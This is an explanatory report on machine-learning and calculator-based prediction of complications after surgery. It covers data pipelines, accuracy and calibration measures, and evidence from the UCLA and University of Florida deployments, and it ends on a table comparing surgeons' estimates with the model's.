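# Real-Time Prediction of Complications After Surgery: Delivery to Clinicians, Alert Safety and Evidence from Deployment

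## What postoperative risk prediction is and how it is judged

Postoperative risk prediction means estimating how likely a particular patient is to die or suffer a complication after an operation. A complication here is any harmful event that follows surgery, such as kidney injury, sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection), delirium or respiratory failure. Surgeons worldwide perform more than 320 million procedures a year (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, 2026). *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine* (Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues, 2024) puts the rate of serious complications at 16% of patients and the death rate at between 1.7% and 5.7%.

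Surgeons and anaesthetists have long estimated these risks from experience or with simple scores. Newer software uses data from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines, notes and vital signs. Some also uses data from operating room monitors.

### One patient's path

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman with bowel cancer, diabetes and slightly weak kidneys visits a clinic three weeks before surgery. Her record already contains her diagnoses, medicines and blood tests, and the anaesthetist adds an ASA class, a standard grade of overall health. The biggest choices are still open, so a high predicted risk might lead the team to delay the operation while they treat her anaemia or bring her blood sugar under control, to choose a smaller procedure, or to book an intensive care bed. Emergency surgery would leave the team much less time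 to prepare.

Intraoperative data are collected during surgery and include ventilator readings, drugs given, blood loss, and blood pressure recorded at least once a minute. Clinicians use them to make quick decisions about what blood pressure to aim for, how much fluid to give and whether to transfuse. A typical target for prediction at this stage is acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden fall in kidney function. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* reports that AKI occurs in 2–25% of operations and that early warning might prompt better control of blood pressure and flow, avoidance of drugs that harm the kidneys, and closer monitoring. But Rohatgi and Mathur (2026), in *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, point out that an anaesthetist in a crisis has little time to check whether a model's output is sound.

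She then goes to the recovery room, where the team knows how the operation went and must decide where she goes next. A prediction could lead them to send her to intensive care instead of an ordinary ward, or to change how often nurses check on her. On the ward, staff usually measure vital signs at intervals. They must decide whether to call a doctor, order a scan or move her to a higher level of care. Rohatgi and Mathur warn that measurements taken at intervals easily miss a decline, and that a fast heart rate or a raised white cell count can be a normal part of recovery. They add that more than half of the complications in the first 30 days occur after the patient has gone home.

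Predictions made later in a patient's care can draw on more information, but clinicians have fewer options for acting on them. For example, a prediction that uses the complete record of an operation comes too late for the operation to be postponed.

### Calculators, automated scores and updated scores

The oldest tools still in wide use are calculators that a clinician fills in by hand. The best known belongs to the American College of Surgeons, whose National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP) collects standardised outcomes from participating hospitals. According to *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, the tool uses 20 facts about the patient and the planned procedure to estimate 19 outcomes, nearly all of them events within 30 days. The college built it from data on more than 5 million operations at 874 hospitals between 2016 and 2020. The original version used regression, which adds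 up weighted risk factors, and developers later enhanced it with machine learning, as Rohatgi and Mathur note. *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a surgeon who knows of a serious risk the form omits can raise every estimate by one or two standard deviations.

The terms on the calculator's opening page, *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, require it to remain a separate web page. A hospital's record system may open it in a new browser window, but no one may embed or automate it. Although the tool's format is old, its parameters were last updated in April 2026, according to the same page.

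POTTER, a phone application for emergency surgery, replaces the fixed form with a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. Predicting death takes 4 to 11 questions. *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018) describes how POTTER was built from 382,960 emergency operations and tested on the following year's NSQIP data. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. POTTER's AUROC for death was 0.916, against 0.898 for the American College of Surgeons' calculator. The college's *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (2024) reports a similar AUROC, 0.90, in a later prospective test of 361 emergency abdominal operations at two hospitals.

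In a 150-patient comparison tabulated by Mevik and colleagues, POTTER scored slightly higher than experienced surgeons at predicting death (0.880 against 0.841) and had a wider lead for prolonged ventilator dependence (0.928 against 0.833). *Mobile Device Application Helps Predict Postoperative Complications* (Altieri, Loftus and colleagues, 2023) is favorable to the application but lists its limits: someone must type in the data, the training outcomes date from 2007–2013, and it uses nothing from the operation itself.

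Automated scores need no manual data entry. Software pulls the inputs from the EHR and computes a risk for every scheduled patient, as the University of Florida's MySurgeryRisk does. Many of these scores use only data from before surgery. The label "real-time" doesn't make clear whether a score uses intraoperative data, since a hospital's computers can recalculate a score continuously without any.

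A smaller group of models updates the risk estimate with data from the operation. For kidney injury, the gain is mostly small. *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*, from the MySurgeryRisk team, reports a rise in AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86. In *Integration of intraoperative data in interpretable machine learning models*, which covers 57,055 operations, AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.896, well within the margin of error. In *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury in Major Noncardiac Surgery*, the extra data correctly moved only 30 of 8,494 patients into a high-risk or low-risk group.

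Models that rely on vital signs may also perform worse at hospitals other than the one where they were developed. In *A deep-learning algorithm using real-time collected intraoperative vital sign signals*, the model that used only those signals scored 0.707 where it was developed, but 0.637 and 0.607 elsewhere. The version that used only preoperative data scored 0.724 where it was developed, and 0.697 and 0.745 elsewhere. Kidney injury may be a special case, because so much of the risk depends on the condition of the patient's kidneys before surgery. Intraoperative data substantially improve prediction of death in hospital, according to the *Risk Stratification* paper.

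### What the models predict

Arina and colleagues sort the outcomes into death, complications and "process" outcomes such as length of stay, readmission or the need for intensive care. Even death is counted differently, within 30 days in one study and within a year in another. Complications are harder to define. Kidney injury has a standard international definition with three stages, based largely on a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Human-AI co-design* counts every stage within seven days, while *Integration of intraoperative data* counts only the two more severe ones. Sepsis is defined even less consistently. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues (2026) found six models aimed mainly at sepsis, with definitions ranging from consensus criteria to billing codes to a quick bedside score.

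Researchers also combine complications into composite outcomes. The main outcome in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* is any of five events within 30 days: death in hospital, unplanned reoperation, prolonged ventilation, new dialysis or infection. The college's "serious complication" covers both cardiac arrest and urinary tract infection. A composite gives the model more events to learn from, but a clinician who sees "30% risk" cannot tell from the number which complication to prevent.

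### Measuring a prediction

Suppose a model gives 200 surgical patients a risk of kidney injury, and 20 of them develop it. Pairing each of those 20 with each of the 180 others gives 3,600 pairs. If the patient who developed kidney injury has the higher score in 2,880 of the pairs, the AUROC is 0.80.

Clinicians cannot act on a ranking alone, so the hospital picks a threshold, the score above which it flags a patient. Here are two possible choices for the same model:

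| | Flag at 20% risk or above | Flag at 10% risk or above |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Sensitivity: share of patients with kidney injury whom the model flags | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged | 144 of 180 (80%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged patients who develop it | 14 of 50 (28%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |

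The lower threshold finds four more cases but produces 36 more false flags. Which threshold is better depends on what a flag leads to, because an intensive care bed costs much more than an extra blood test. The positive predictive value also falls as the outcome becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs, and the AUROC does not measure it. If the 200 predictions add up to 20 expected cases and 20 occur, the model is right on average. A faulty version that doubles every prediction would keep the patients in the same order, so its AUROC would still be 0.80, but its predictions would add up to 40 cases, and a patient with a 15% risk would get a prediction of 30%. With the threshold at 20%, it would also flag 90 people instead of 50.

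*Single-Center External Validation and Calibration of the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Ergin, Ergin and colleagues, 2026) tested the calculator's current version on 198 emergency bowel cancer patients from one Istanbul hospital. The calculator predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.882 and 24.3 expected deaths against 25 actual ones. It also ranked patients reasonably well by their risk of pneumonia, with an AUROC of 0.768, but it predicted a pneumonia rate of 7.3% and the hospital recorded 25.3%. A surgeon could have used it to identify the patients at greater risk of pneumonia, but would have given them far too low an estimate of that risk. Part of the gap may come from how pneumonia cases were counted, since the researchers took diagnoses from routine notes without checking them against the American College of Surgeons' definitions.

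### Four questions

All these measures assess how well a model predicts. A hospital also needs to know whether the model runs reliably on live data, whether it changes what clinicians do, and whether patients do better as a result.

A model that predicts well on old records may not work in live use. Researchers usually build models from completed records, which include late laboratory results and final procedure codes that may not be available on the morning of surgery. Arina and colleagues found models that depended on insurance codes, or on continuous brain-wave data that most hospitals do not routinely collect. In *Machine learning models in clinical practice for the prediction of postoperative complications*, Stam, Ingwersen and colleagues (2023) recommend a silent trial, in which researchers run a model alongside normal care without letting it affect that care, and compare its predictions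 with what happens.

A score can pass that test and still not affect any decision, for example if it arrives after the team has chosen the patient's bed or repeats what the surgeon already thought. Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*, therefore count an output as decision support only if it could inform a specific choice by a clinician.

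A changed decision does not always help the patient either. The best-studied example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, commercial software that analyses the arterial pressure waveform and warns of low blood pressure a few minutes ahead. Mevik and colleagues include a randomised trial of 60 patients in which the median time with low pressure was 8 minutes with the warnings and 33 minutes without. Adverse events did not differ, but the trial was far too small to detect a modest effect on complications. A larger trial, with 214 patients, found no difference even in blood pressure.

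Acting on a prediction could harm some patients. Stam and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts leaks where the surgeon has rejoined the bowel. Surgeons who trust it may create more stomas (openings that divert the bowel through the abdominal wall), including in patients who would have healed without one.

### How few models pass the first test

Most published models have not been properly tested even on how well they predict. Arina and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2023 and found 103 studies of machine learning tools for surgical patients. Three quarters tested their model at a single centre. Only 13% did external validation, which means testing the model on data wholly separate from those used to build it. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's patients and records, and testing it on more data from that hospital will not reveal this.

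The reviewers also applied PROBAST, a checklist for flaws in design or analysis that can make a model look better than it is, and rated 90% of the studies at high or uncertain risk of bias. Many studies reported little about calibration. Of the 21 studies that predicted death, 19 either left out important measures or reported low sensitivity or a low positive predictive value. Only one of the 103 studies was a randomised trial, which was unblinded and had 68 patients.

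The review left out tools based only on logistic regression, so its figures do not describe traditional calculators such as the college's original one. They are also three years old. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, by Alghoul and colleagues, is more recent but covers a narrower field. It searched up to August 2026 and included 45 studies of models for sepsis, wound infection and related complications, mostly after abdominal surgery. Fifteen had tested the main model on later patients, at other centres or through independent investigators. That third is not directly comparable with the earlier 13%, because it includes tests on later patients from the same hospital. Only eight studies (18%) reported validation at another centre. The drop in performance at other centres varied. One sepsis model's AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782, although the definition of sepsis changed between the two datasets, while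 another's fell only from 0.876 to 0.863.

Risk of bias was low in 8 of the 45 studies, unclear in 27 and high in 10. Nine reported a proper calibration analysis. None tested prospectively whether using the model changed care or outcomes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* describes much the same pattern for lung complications, where studies have mostly measured prediction. Mevik and colleagues searched across surgery, up to January 2025, for tools that researchers had tried prospectively. They found 19 studies, 11 of them on the blood pressure index.

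## How hospital data becomes a live risk score

A chain of programs called a data pipeline produces the live risk score. It copies data from the hospital's systems, converts them to the form the model needs, handles errors and gaps, runs the model and puts the result where a clinician can find it. The pipeline has to do this unattended for every patient on the schedule, before the team makes the decision the score should inform. Researchers who work on old records, by contrast, can do much of this by hand and start again if something looks wrong.

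### Getting the data out

Hospitals rarely keep all their data in one place. The laboratory, pharmacy, operating room schedule and anaesthetic record may each run on separate software, and the main EHR database is better suited to looking up one patient than to analysing thousands. Many hospitals therefore copy their data into a separate reporting database, often overnight. An overnight copy is fine for research but too slow for a live score, because a patient who arrived through the emergency department at noon would not appear in it until the next day.

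For faster access, hospitals rely mostly on two standards from Health Level Seven International (HL7), an organisation that writes rules for exchanging health data. Under the older standard, which most people just call HL7, the system that records an event, such as an admission or a finished blood test, sends a short structured text message to the other systems that need the information.

The newer standard, Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"), works more like a website. A program requests a particular item, such as all of a patient's creatinine results since Monday, and receives it in a standard structure. The same request should in principle work on any vendor's record system, but a connection that works at one hospital usually needs adjusting at the next. Vendors differ in which data they offer through FHIR, and hospitals differ in how they fill in the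 optional fields.

### Putting the data into a common format

The extracted data may still carry local names and units. One laboratory may report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and another in micromoles per litre, which makes the number about 88 times larger. If a model built on milligrams per decilitre received values in micromoles per litre, a healthy patient would appear to have severe kidney failure, and the software might not report an error. Someone has to keep a table that links each local name and unit to the right model input, and update it whenever the laboratory changes its labels.

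The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model addresses this problem with a shared set of database tables, for people, visits, drugs, measurements and so on, and one standard code for each concept. A researcher can write a query once and run it at every hospital that has converted its records. Unlike FHIR and HL7, which cover how data travel between systems, OMOP covers how a hospital stores them for analysis. It grew out of drug-safety research, and hospitals generally refresh their OMOP copies in batches, so it is more useful for building and testing a model across hospitals than for supplying a model with data minute by minute.

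Converting units and codes cannot remove every difference between hospitals' records. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, used data on 173,990 operations from one hospital in Seoul and one in Chengdu. They had to align laboratory units and drug codes, then sort the operations into nine broad groups that both hospitals' records could support. One group, "other", includes both surgery on peripheral blood vessels and surgery on the lymphatic system.

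### Handling errors and gaps

Automated checks screen for values that cannot be right. Huang and colleagues set plausible limits for each measurement and treated anything outside them as missing. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* instead pulled the most extreme 0.5% of values at each end back to a cut-off, and MySurgeryRisk's developers replaced the top and bottom 1% of laboratory results. All these rules can remove or alter correct readings, because an extreme value may be a typing error or may come from a very sick patient.

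Missing values are more common than errors, and they can be informative. A blood test may be missing because the doctor thought the patient was too healthy to need one. Xue, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Use of Machine Learning to Develop and Evaluate Models*, replaced each missing preoperative value with zero and added a marker to show that it was missing. On their pneumonia data, this gave better predictions than the other methods they compared.

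Measurements taken during surgery need a different approach because they arrive at irregular times. Huang and colleagues divided each operation into five-minute intervals and took the median of each interval's readings. For numerical measurements, they filled empty intervals by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, and carried the last reading forward into any intervals after it. They also recorded which values were measured and which were filled in.

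The straight-line method would cause problems in a system that produced scores during an operation. Suppose a patient's temperature is recorded at 10:00 and 10:20. The method uses both readings to estimate the temperature at 10:10, but a live system at 10:10 would have only the first. It would have to carry that reading forward, so the model would receive slightly different inputs from those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in their main analysis by scoring each patient at the end of surgery, when all the readings are available.

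### Running the model and returning the score

The calculation itself is quick. In a test by Huang and colleagues, their neural network took a median of 11.4 milliseconds per patient on a graphics processor, not counting the time to extract and prepare the data. Engineers mainly have to decide when to run the model, which could be at fixed times, after a certain event or whenever new data arrive.

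The score then has to go back into the record, usually through an HL7 message or a FHIR request that fills in a field. A hospital can show that field as a column in a patient list, put it on a separate page or use it to trigger an alert.

Connecting a finished model to the patient record can be slow. Universiteit Leiden (2025) described PERISCOPE, its hospital's tool for predicting infections after surgery, as ready to use in May 2025. A researcher on the project called integration with the patient record "the biggest challenge" and expected the tool to go live in mid-2026. *LUMC test AI voor vroegtijdig opsporen infecties na operatie* (Peters, 2026) reports that the hospital was starting a clinical pilot in September 2026.

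A score can also be of little use even when it reaches the record. Singapore General Hospital has routinely used a model called CARES-ML since 2023 to estimate, before surgery, the risk of death within 30 days and of an intensive care stay longer than 24 hours. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it. They thought it was promising for ambiguous cases, but they could not see what went into the score and found the interface fragmented. Many felt it added little to their own judgement, and using it had become a matter of procedure.

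### The UCLA deployment

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran a complete risk-score pipeline at its larger hospital from May 2021 to December 2023. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes it from start to finish. The model estimates an adult inpatient's risk of dying in hospital after surgery. It uses only data from before the operation, despite the "real-time" in the paper's title. It is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and its developers trained it on operations from 2013 to 2018. They left out the ASA class so that the score would not depend on a clinician's opinion.

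Every 15 minutes, a FHIR connection fetched the current list of surgical inpatients directly from the EHR. Every six hours, software extracted the clinical variables, combined them with data from other sources, checked them and loaded them into a small database for live use. A new blood result might therefore take six hours to affect the score. This delay probably mattered little for most patients, because the data transfer came an average of 16.4 hours before surgery. For someone who had surgery within a few hours, the score could have missed the latest results.

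The model ran whenever data arrived. If the score was above 0.5 and had changed since the last run, the pipeline sent it back as an HL7 message, which filled a custom field named "High Risk for Mortality". Patients above the threshold appeared on a list in the EHR. Automated checks alerted staff if any part of the process failed.

The model's output rises with the risk of death, but its developers did not design it as a probability, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance of death. Wingert and colleagues chose 0.5 as the threshold partly because it flagged a manageable number of patients each day. It was also close to 0.43, the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.

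### What the model lost on the way to live use

The original model used 58 variables and the live one used 32. Every variable needed its own connection to a database with limited capacity, so the team dropped 24 timestamps that hardly affected the output. They also dropped the procedure code and the admission case number, because neither was available until after surgery. They removed the patient's location before surgery because the EHR sometimes listed it as "perioperative" for people who had come from a ward or intensive care.

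The original model had an AUROC of 0.925. The live version, which lacked 26 of the original variables, scored about 0.87 (the paper's abstract gives 0.874 and its results section 0.870). Wingert and colleagues think that the smaller set of variables probably explains much of the difference, and that model drift, a change in performance over time, played little part. But the patients changed as well. The original test included outpatients, who seldom die and are therefore easy to rank below very sick inpatients. It also counted repeat operations on the same person, which may have made the original model look slightly better than it was. Because both the model and the patients changed, we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the missing variables.

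A more useful comparison is with the ASA class, which an anaesthetist assigns anyway. The figures below use the threshold that maximised each method's sum of sensitivity and specificity. For the model, that threshold is slightly lower than the one used for the list.

| | Live model | ASA class |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.870 | 0.814 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 67% |
| Specificity | 75% | 84% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.8% | 6.9% |
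| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.111 | 0.103 |

The model ranked patients by risk more accurately and flagged more of those who died, but about 94 of every 100 patients it flagged survived, mainly because only 1.56% of patients in the dataset died. The last row summarises the trade-off between positive predictive value and sensitivity across all thresholds, which is often more informative than the AUROC when an outcome is rare. The two methods scored almost the same on that measure.

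The paper also reports that the model was better calibrated than the ASA class, but the evidence is weak. The comparison uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with death counted as 1 and survival as 0. A Brier score for probabilities cannot exceed 1, yet the paper gives the ASA class a score of 8.5, presumably because the calculation treated grades from 1 to 5 as probabilities. The model scored 0.124, much worse than the score of about 0.015 from predicting a 1.56% risk for every patient. This is consistent with the team's warning that the model's output is not a probability, so nobody should quote it to a patient as one.

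### What the UCLA list changed

For the first ten months, the scores went into the EHR, but clinicians had no list to review. The list opened in March 2022 as a passive display, so clinicians had to choose to look at it. UCLA asked the "float" anaesthetist, who covers inpatient operations added to the schedule, to check it on weekdays between 07:00 and 17:00. About ten anaesthetists took turns in the role.

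The pipeline worked technically, transferring data for 3,858 cases, of which 2,346 (60.8%) went on to surgery, and sending an average of 9.5 scores a day to the EHR. Clinical use was much more limited. The EHR linked to a voluntary three-question survey about each flagged patient, which had a response rate of 9.4%. Respondents reported evaluating 260 cases and acting on 35 of them (13.4%) by ordering more tests, treating a problem before surgery, recommending a particular anaesthetic technique or talking to the surgical team.

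Wingert and colleagues compared monthly death rates before, during and after the list's use, and found no significant change in either the level or the trend when use of the list began or ended. This was true both for patients with scores above 0.5, whose odds of death had already been falling by about 0.3% a month before the list existed, and for all surgical inpatients.

This result is very weak evidence about whether such a list could save lives. If roughly 6% of flagged patients die, about two deaths would be expected among the 35 patients whose care changed, and preventing both would not have been detectable in a period with 740 deaths. The true number of changed cases could be higher, by an unknown amount, because some anaesthetists may have acted without filling in the survey. UCLA also had no control group and did not randomly assign patients or clinicians to have the list. A before-and-after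 comparison cannot separate the list's effect from other changes at the hospital between 2013 and 2025, and the team had to reconstruct what the scores would have been in the years before launch.

Flagged patients who received an intervention had more kidney injury and longer hospital stays than flagged patients who did not, most likely because anaesthetists intervened for the patients who looked sickest. Wingert and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from the comparison.

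The team also suggests that uptake was low partly because a high predicted risk of death often doesn't point to any particular action, a problem unrelated to the pipeline. If an anaesthetist learns that a patient may develop kidney injury, they can avoid certain drugs and watch blood pressure more closely. When the prediction is death, they have probably noticed already that the patient is very ill, and they still have to work out what is likely to go wrong. The team expects more clinical value from predicting outcomes that have clearer treatments.

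### What data from the operation add

UCLA's model uses no intraoperative data. Researchers test how much such data matters by building one model with preoperative data only and another with intraoperative data added, then comparing the two on the same patients.

Xue and colleagues used data from 111,888 operations at one US medical centre between 2012 and 2016 to predict complications after surgery. The intraoperative data included vital signs, ventilator settings and drugs at one-minute intervals. The team summarised each series with nine statistics, such as its minimum, mean and trend. This gave them 504 intraoperative variables to use with 125 preoperative ones. Preoperative data alone predicted every complication better than intraoperative data alone, and combining the two was slightly better still.

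Later work found larger gains for some outcomes. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications* covers 35,702 planned operations at three Japanese hospitals. It adds seven variables to the preoperative set: the length of the operation, the fluid balance, the amounts of three blood products, and the heart rate and blood pressure six hours after surgery. Because the last two are measured after the operation, the gain comes partly from the early recovery period. In cardiac surgery, Mathis and colleagues combined EHR data with processed waveforms (continuous traces from the heart monitor, the arterial line and the finger sensor). A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence for the prediction of postoperative complications in the critically ill*, gives their results.

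| Source | Outcome | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Delirium | 0.002 |
| | Blood clot in the lung | 0.009 |
| | Deep vein clot | 0.016 |
| | Pneumonia | 0.019 |
| | Acute kidney injury | 0.032 |
| *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications* | Infection | 0.021 |
| | Death, reoperation, prolonged ventilation or new dialysis | 0.058 |
| Mathis and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence for the prediction of postoperative complications in the critically ill* | Deterioration after cardiac surgery | 0.068 to 0.162 |

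The gains seem to depend on how closely the outcome is tied to events in the operating room. Delirium and infection have many causes that exist before surgery or arise days after it. The "deterioration" that Mathis and colleagues predicted includes long periods of low blood pressure and the use of drugs to raise it. Blood pressure traces should predict these problems well, so it is not surprising that this study has the largest figure in the table. That figure may not carry over to other complications.

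Performance at the threshold can also improve usefully when AUROC barely changes. Adding intraoperative data raised the AUROC of the MySurgeryRisk team's kidney injury model by only 0.02, but *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform* reports that its sensitivity rose from 68% to 81%. In a later version covering several complications, the added data improved overall classification by 2.4% for wound complications and 11.2% for death in hospital.

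In the Japanese study, the added data improved the model's ranking of patients but not its calibration. For the outcome that combined death, reoperation, ventilation and dialysis, this model had a calibration slope of 0.595, well below the ideal of 1, which means that its high predictions were too high and its low ones too low. A hospital could use such a model to decide whom to reassess first, but it would have to recalibrate the model on its own patients before showing anyone a risk percentage.

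Using intraoperative data also delays the score, because the complete record exists only when the operation is over. Huang and colleagues tested whether their model could produce a score earlier by removing the last 30 minutes of data from each operation. The AUROC for death in hospital fell only from 0.938 to 0.931 in Seoul and from 0.907 to 0.902 in Chengdu. A score at that point would leave time to arrange an intensive care bed. However, the researchers knew when each operation had ended, whereas a live system would have to estimate the end time or, as the team proposes, wait for a signal such as the start of wound closure. The small drop in AUROC also does not show that the earlier intraoperative data were valuable, because the model still had the patient's ASA class and preoperative blood tests.

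### Why live monitor feeds are harder to obtain

Many of these models use the anaesthetic record rather than a direct feed from the monitors. The record typically stores a blood pressure or heart rate every minute or every few minutes. Over a three-hour operation, one value a minute gives 180 values, while a single waveform sampled 125 times a second gives 1.35 million. Hospitals have little clinical reason to keep the full waveforms, and many discard them.

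The monitors may also sit on a separate network and use the manufacturer's own data format. A monitor usually belongs to a room, so the software has to track which patient is connected to it. If staff update that link late, the data are assigned to the wrong patient. Clocks on different devices may differ by a few minutes, which matters when a model relates a drug dose to the fall in blood pressure that followed it. The signals also contain false readings. Flushing an arterial line, for example, produces a brief spike that looks like dangerously high pressure. Researchers can remove such readings later, but a live system has to recognise them within seconds.

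These problems grow when a model uses data from several hospitals. The Japanese team left out waveforms because the three hospitals, all part of one medical school, did not have high-resolution signals in a standard form. The researchers also considered single summary values from waveforms too unreliable for training a model. The seven variables they added are cruder than waveforms, but all three hospitals record them routinely.

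The Hypotension Prediction Index largely avoids this difficulty because it can work without a connection to the EHR. Its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, supplies the software with its own sensor and monitor. This helps explain why 11 of the 19 prospective studies that Mevik and colleagues found were on the index. Edwards funded seven of those 11. At least five of the other eight studies tested tools that use only information from before surgery, such as POTTER.

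### What a silent trial can reveal

A hospital can find many of these faults with a silent trial, which runs the whole pipeline on current patients before any clinician relies on a score. Besides checking the predictions, the team can see how many patients receive a score, whether the scores arrive in time, and how many patients a given threshold would flag each day. The team cannot learn these last three things from a test on old records, because researchers have usually excluded or repaired the incomplete cases first.

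DESIRE is a model that helps staff decide who can leave hospital. On the second day after surgery, it predicts whether a patient will still need care that only a hospital can provide. Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam, chose its ward for gastrointestinal and cancer surgery as the first place to test it. Skipr's *Erasmus MC test AI om ligduur na operatie te verkorten* lists the length of the operation and the patient's medicines and condition among the model's inputs. DESIRE therefore uses some information from the operation, but it does not need a live feed from the monitors.

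A silent trial would show how many patients, if any, such a model could not score because of missing data. An AUROC would not show this, because it can only be calculated for patients who have a score. Staff would need to know that a missing score does not mean low risk, and the hospital would need to check whether some kinds of patients go unscored more often than others.

Corrupted data can be more dangerous than a missing score, because the model may still return a plausible number. If a wrong start time turned a seven-hour operation into a one-hour one, a patient recovering from major surgery could appear ready to go home. Ward staff would have no reason to suspect the score, because they would see only the score, not the recorded duration. During a silent trial, the team can compare the inputs with the original records before anyone acts on a score.

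Erasmus MC has also registered a trial in which clinicians will use DESIRE's output. According to a copy of the registry entry published by Syfrah (2026), the hospital plans to enrol 103 patients after gastrointestinal or cancer surgery. The software will give a yes or no answer, using a cautious threshold, and doctors will remain responsible for the decision. The trial was due to start in June 2026 and was not yet recruiting when the entry was last verified in February. Its main outcome is the share of patients who, within 30 days of an early move to a rehabilitation area, unexpectedly need more hospital care, such as another operation, intravenous antibiotics or an emergency readmission. The trial has no comparison group, so it can show how often an early move goes wrong but not whether using the software improves or worsens patients' outcomes.

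## Delivering predictions to surgeons' phones

The University of Florida designed its system, MySurgeryRisk, to send predictions to an app on the surgeon's phone, whereas UCLA's anaesthetists had to open a list in the patient record to see who was at high risk. Surgeons spend much of the day in operating rooms and on wards, so a phone may reach them when a desktop screen would not. MySurgeryRisk bases its predictions only on data from before surgery.

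### From the hospital's servers to the app

*Intelligent Perioperative System* (Feng, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) describes the original design. A program repeatedly checks the university's clinical data store for new files and joins each patient's admission details, laboratory results and medicines into one record. Other programs clean that record and run the models, and a web page and a phone app display the results. The prototype ran on four servers and took an average of 60 seconds to process a record. That figure doesn't include any delay before new files reached the data store, so a score could be based on old blood results even when processing was fast.

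*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Ren, Loftus and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that uses the OMOP data model, the FHIR exchange standard and records from the year before the operation. The best-performing models are random forests with 135 inputs, which cover the patient's demographic and social background, diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results. They estimate the risk of death within 30 and 90 days and of eight complications: an intensive care stay longer than 48 hours, ventilation longer than 48 hours, kidney injury, sepsis, blood clots in the veins, and cardiovascular, neurological and wound complications.

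According to UF Health's press release about the study, *UF researchers' artificial intelligence platform accurately predicts surgical complications*, the system also collected vital signs during operations. But the paper lists only preoperative inputs, and the release describes gathering data from ventilators and anaesthesia machines as future work.

The app runs on iOS and Android. It opens on the day's operating list, according to *Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications*. Surgeons can look up a patient and see the predicted risk of each complication, with the three factors that contributed most to it. A separate display compares the surgeon's complication patterns over time with those of colleagues.

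The earlier web portal could not push a message to surgeons when a score was ready, and its charts did not fit a small screen. The phone version fixed both problems, loaded data about ten times faster and let surgeons log in with a fingerprint. Ren and colleagues give no figures for how many messages surgeons opened, how soon they opened them or whether they acted on them.

### Accuracy on later patients

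The study covers 74,417 operations at the university's hospital in Gainesville between June 2014 and September 2020. The team developed the models on the first 52,117 and tested them on the 22,300 that followed. In that prospective test, the AUROCs of the 135-input random forests ranged from 0.78 for wound complications to 0.91 for prolonged ventilation. The AUROC for death was 0.84 at both 30 and 90 days. The largest fall in AUROC from the development data was 0.03, for long intensive care stays.

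More inputs helped only slightly. For kidney injury, the AUROC was 0.81 with 55 inputs and 0.82 with 135.

Ren and colleagues measured how well the models ranked and classified patients but did not report calibration, a significant gap because the app shows surgeons a risk for each complication. Wound complications followed 14.7% of operations in the development period and 21.6% in the test period. Unless the inputs accounted for that rise, a model trained on the earlier patients would have underestimated later patients' risk.

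The test also used only one hospital's patients. The team calls the lack of external validation the platform's main limitation.

### Did surgeons change their minds?

Sixty-seven surgeons registered for the web portal and app and used them. The app could record a surgeon's estimate before and after they saw the model's, and the team collected both for 100 cases. The table gives the AUROCs for those cases, with the model's result in the full test group for comparison.

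| Complication | Surgeons, before seeing the model | Model, same cases | Surgeons, after seeing the model | Model, all 22,300 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Cardiovascular | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Long intensive care stay | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Wound | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Neurological, including delirium | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
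| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Prolonged ventilation | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Kidney injury (97 cases) | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

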